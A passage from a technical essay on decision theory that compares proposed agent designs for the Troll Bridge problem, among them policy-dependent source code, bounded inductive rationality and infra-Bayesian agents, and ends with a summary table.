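The agent's choice at the bridge depends on which other program it imagines. A commenter recommended changing the real program as little as possible, so that it takes the other action only in this one situation. But a program that crosses only because of an inserted exception is not crossing for a good reason. Taylor concedes that many such edits are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them.

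Demski also objected that the agent may compare worlds when it should compare actions. Suppose it has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid 10 while going right pays 5. A program that still went right would be odd, and the world most likely to contain it might be odd too. If going right pays 100 in that world, the agent will go right in the real world and get only 5.

He sketched how this could continue indefinitely, using a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The Nth program goes right if it has had at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of these programs belong to worlds with very high payoffs, the agent can expect to find one by about N = 10. Whenever the share of turns on which it went right falls to 10%, it imitates that program and goes right again. The agent would lose 0.5 a round forever and behave as if it had an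 exploration rule that never faded, even though it had no such rule.

Taylor answered that the alternative is stranger, because it is hard to imagine a perfect maximiser choosing the lower payoff but easy to imagine that an agent that goes right is not a perfect maximiser. Demski came to find the approach more plausible but still expected it to fail in the way he had described. Taylor had not specified a full decision procedure, so Demski's objection cannot be tested against a definite design.

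### Testing hypotheses by following them

In their theory of bounded inductive rationality, Oesterheld and colleagues define a payoff only for the action the agent takes. They are wary of comparisons with other actions, partly because these can favour choices that earn less. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns ¼ + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 on average and has a regret of p²/4. Always taking one box earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while always taking both earns 0.25 with no regret.

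Their criterion requires the agent to test hypotheses that promise more than it expects. It also requires that the agent not expect more, on average, than it gets. The agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual payoffs keeps growing as it runs tests. A proof that crossing is bad is therefore not enough to justify rejecting the hypothesis that recommends crossing.

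The paper's algorithm has no separate exploration step, because it tests a hypothesis whenever that hypothesis wins the bidding. The agent adopts the winning bid as its own estimate. A troll could tell a test from an established preference only by checking whether the winning hypothesis is spending past earnings or the allowance that every hypothesis receives.

Suppose the troll does this. One hypothesis recommends crossing and promises 1, while a well-funded rival recommends staying and bids 0.5. If the crossing hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/n in round n, it can outbid its rival about 26 times in a million rounds, and every crossing fails. The agent keeps expecting 0.5 and has good evidence against crossing, so it satisfies both parts of the criterion. An agent that always crosses deliberately, expects 1 and gets 1 also satisfies both parts, so the theory allows both outcomes at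 the bridge. If the troll instead went by the agent's own estimate, the first crossing would count as deliberate, and the hypothesis that recommended it would earn 1 and could keep winning.

The paper also uses the punishment of tests to prove that two such agents playing a game can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself with a fixed action. In the proof, the agents follow the pattern in most rounds and test nothing. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more, and the other responds with whatever action hurts the tester most, so all of those hypotheses fail.

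This can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can also sustain much worse patterns. With the payoffs used for NicerBot, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Two agents that both defect in 90% of rounds and both cooperate in the other 10% would average 1.1 each, which is enough for the theorem to apply. Each would respond to the other's exploration as the troll does, and neither would get the 2 it could get if both always cooperated.

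### Agents that plan for the worst case

Infra-Bayesian agents, such as the one Aryal and colleagues described in 2026, compare policies by their worst-case results. Their hypotheses can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, one of the theory's developers asked Demski for a case in which such an agent would fail because it does not "respect logic". An agent respects logic if it gives probability 1 to what its logic proves and 0 to what its logic disproves.

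Demski replied that he was not predicting a failure, but that he did not see how to pose an interesting version of Troll Bridge for an agent that does not respect logic. The obvious translation is a troll that punishes exploration, which he considers too unlike the original. The developer suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian form of modal logic, but did not know what the result would be.

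Demski thought it quite plausible that these agents would handle the bridge well by eventually discarding any hypothesis that did badly there. That would solve the problem, but he mainly wanted to know how an agent that reasons logically should think about it, which this solution would not explain.

Whether these agents succeed also depends on how they try out their hypotheses. The developer gave a simple example of guaranteed learning. The agent has a finite number of hypotheses, nothing carries over from one episode to the next, and the bandit algorithm Exp3 chooses which hypothesis to follow. Exp3 chooses at random, so a troll could treat its less likely choices as exploration. A hypothesis that recommends crossing would then fail whenever Exp3 chose it, unless the agent already favoured it. Planning for the worst case could make a pessimistic start more likely, because an agent that cannot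 rule out a broken bridge values crossing at 0.

### How the designs compare

In the table, B is the statement that crossing leads to an explosion.

| Design | Step of the Troll Bridge proof that it blocks | Exploration trigger that remains | What its authors have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive counterfactuals | From a proof of B to the agent staying | High value of information | No learning result; Demski's bet counts against it |
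| Restrictive counterfactuals | The same step, but only inside the hypothetical | High value of information | Nothing general; one illustration with chosen numbers |
| Refundable conditional bets | From a proof of B to a low value for crossing | Chicken rule | Nothing; the contract is still only an idea |
| Limits on traders' bets | From a proof of B to the market believing B | Random exploration | The agent learns to cross, if an unproved lemma holds |
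| Predictable exploration of policies | None, if Demski's sketch is right | Random exploration in an early market | Nothing |
| Policy-dependent source code | Depends on which program the agent imagines | None by design, though odd imagined worlds could act as one | Nothing; no full decision procedure |
| Bounded inductive rationality | From a proof of B to rejecting crossing without tests | A hypothesis saving enough to win a round | Agents of this kind exist and earn guaranteed payoffs, but the guarantee at the bridge is only 0.5 |
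| Infra-Bayesian agents | Unclear, since nobody has posed the proof for them | The random choice of a hypothesis, if they use Exp3 | Learning in some environments without traps |
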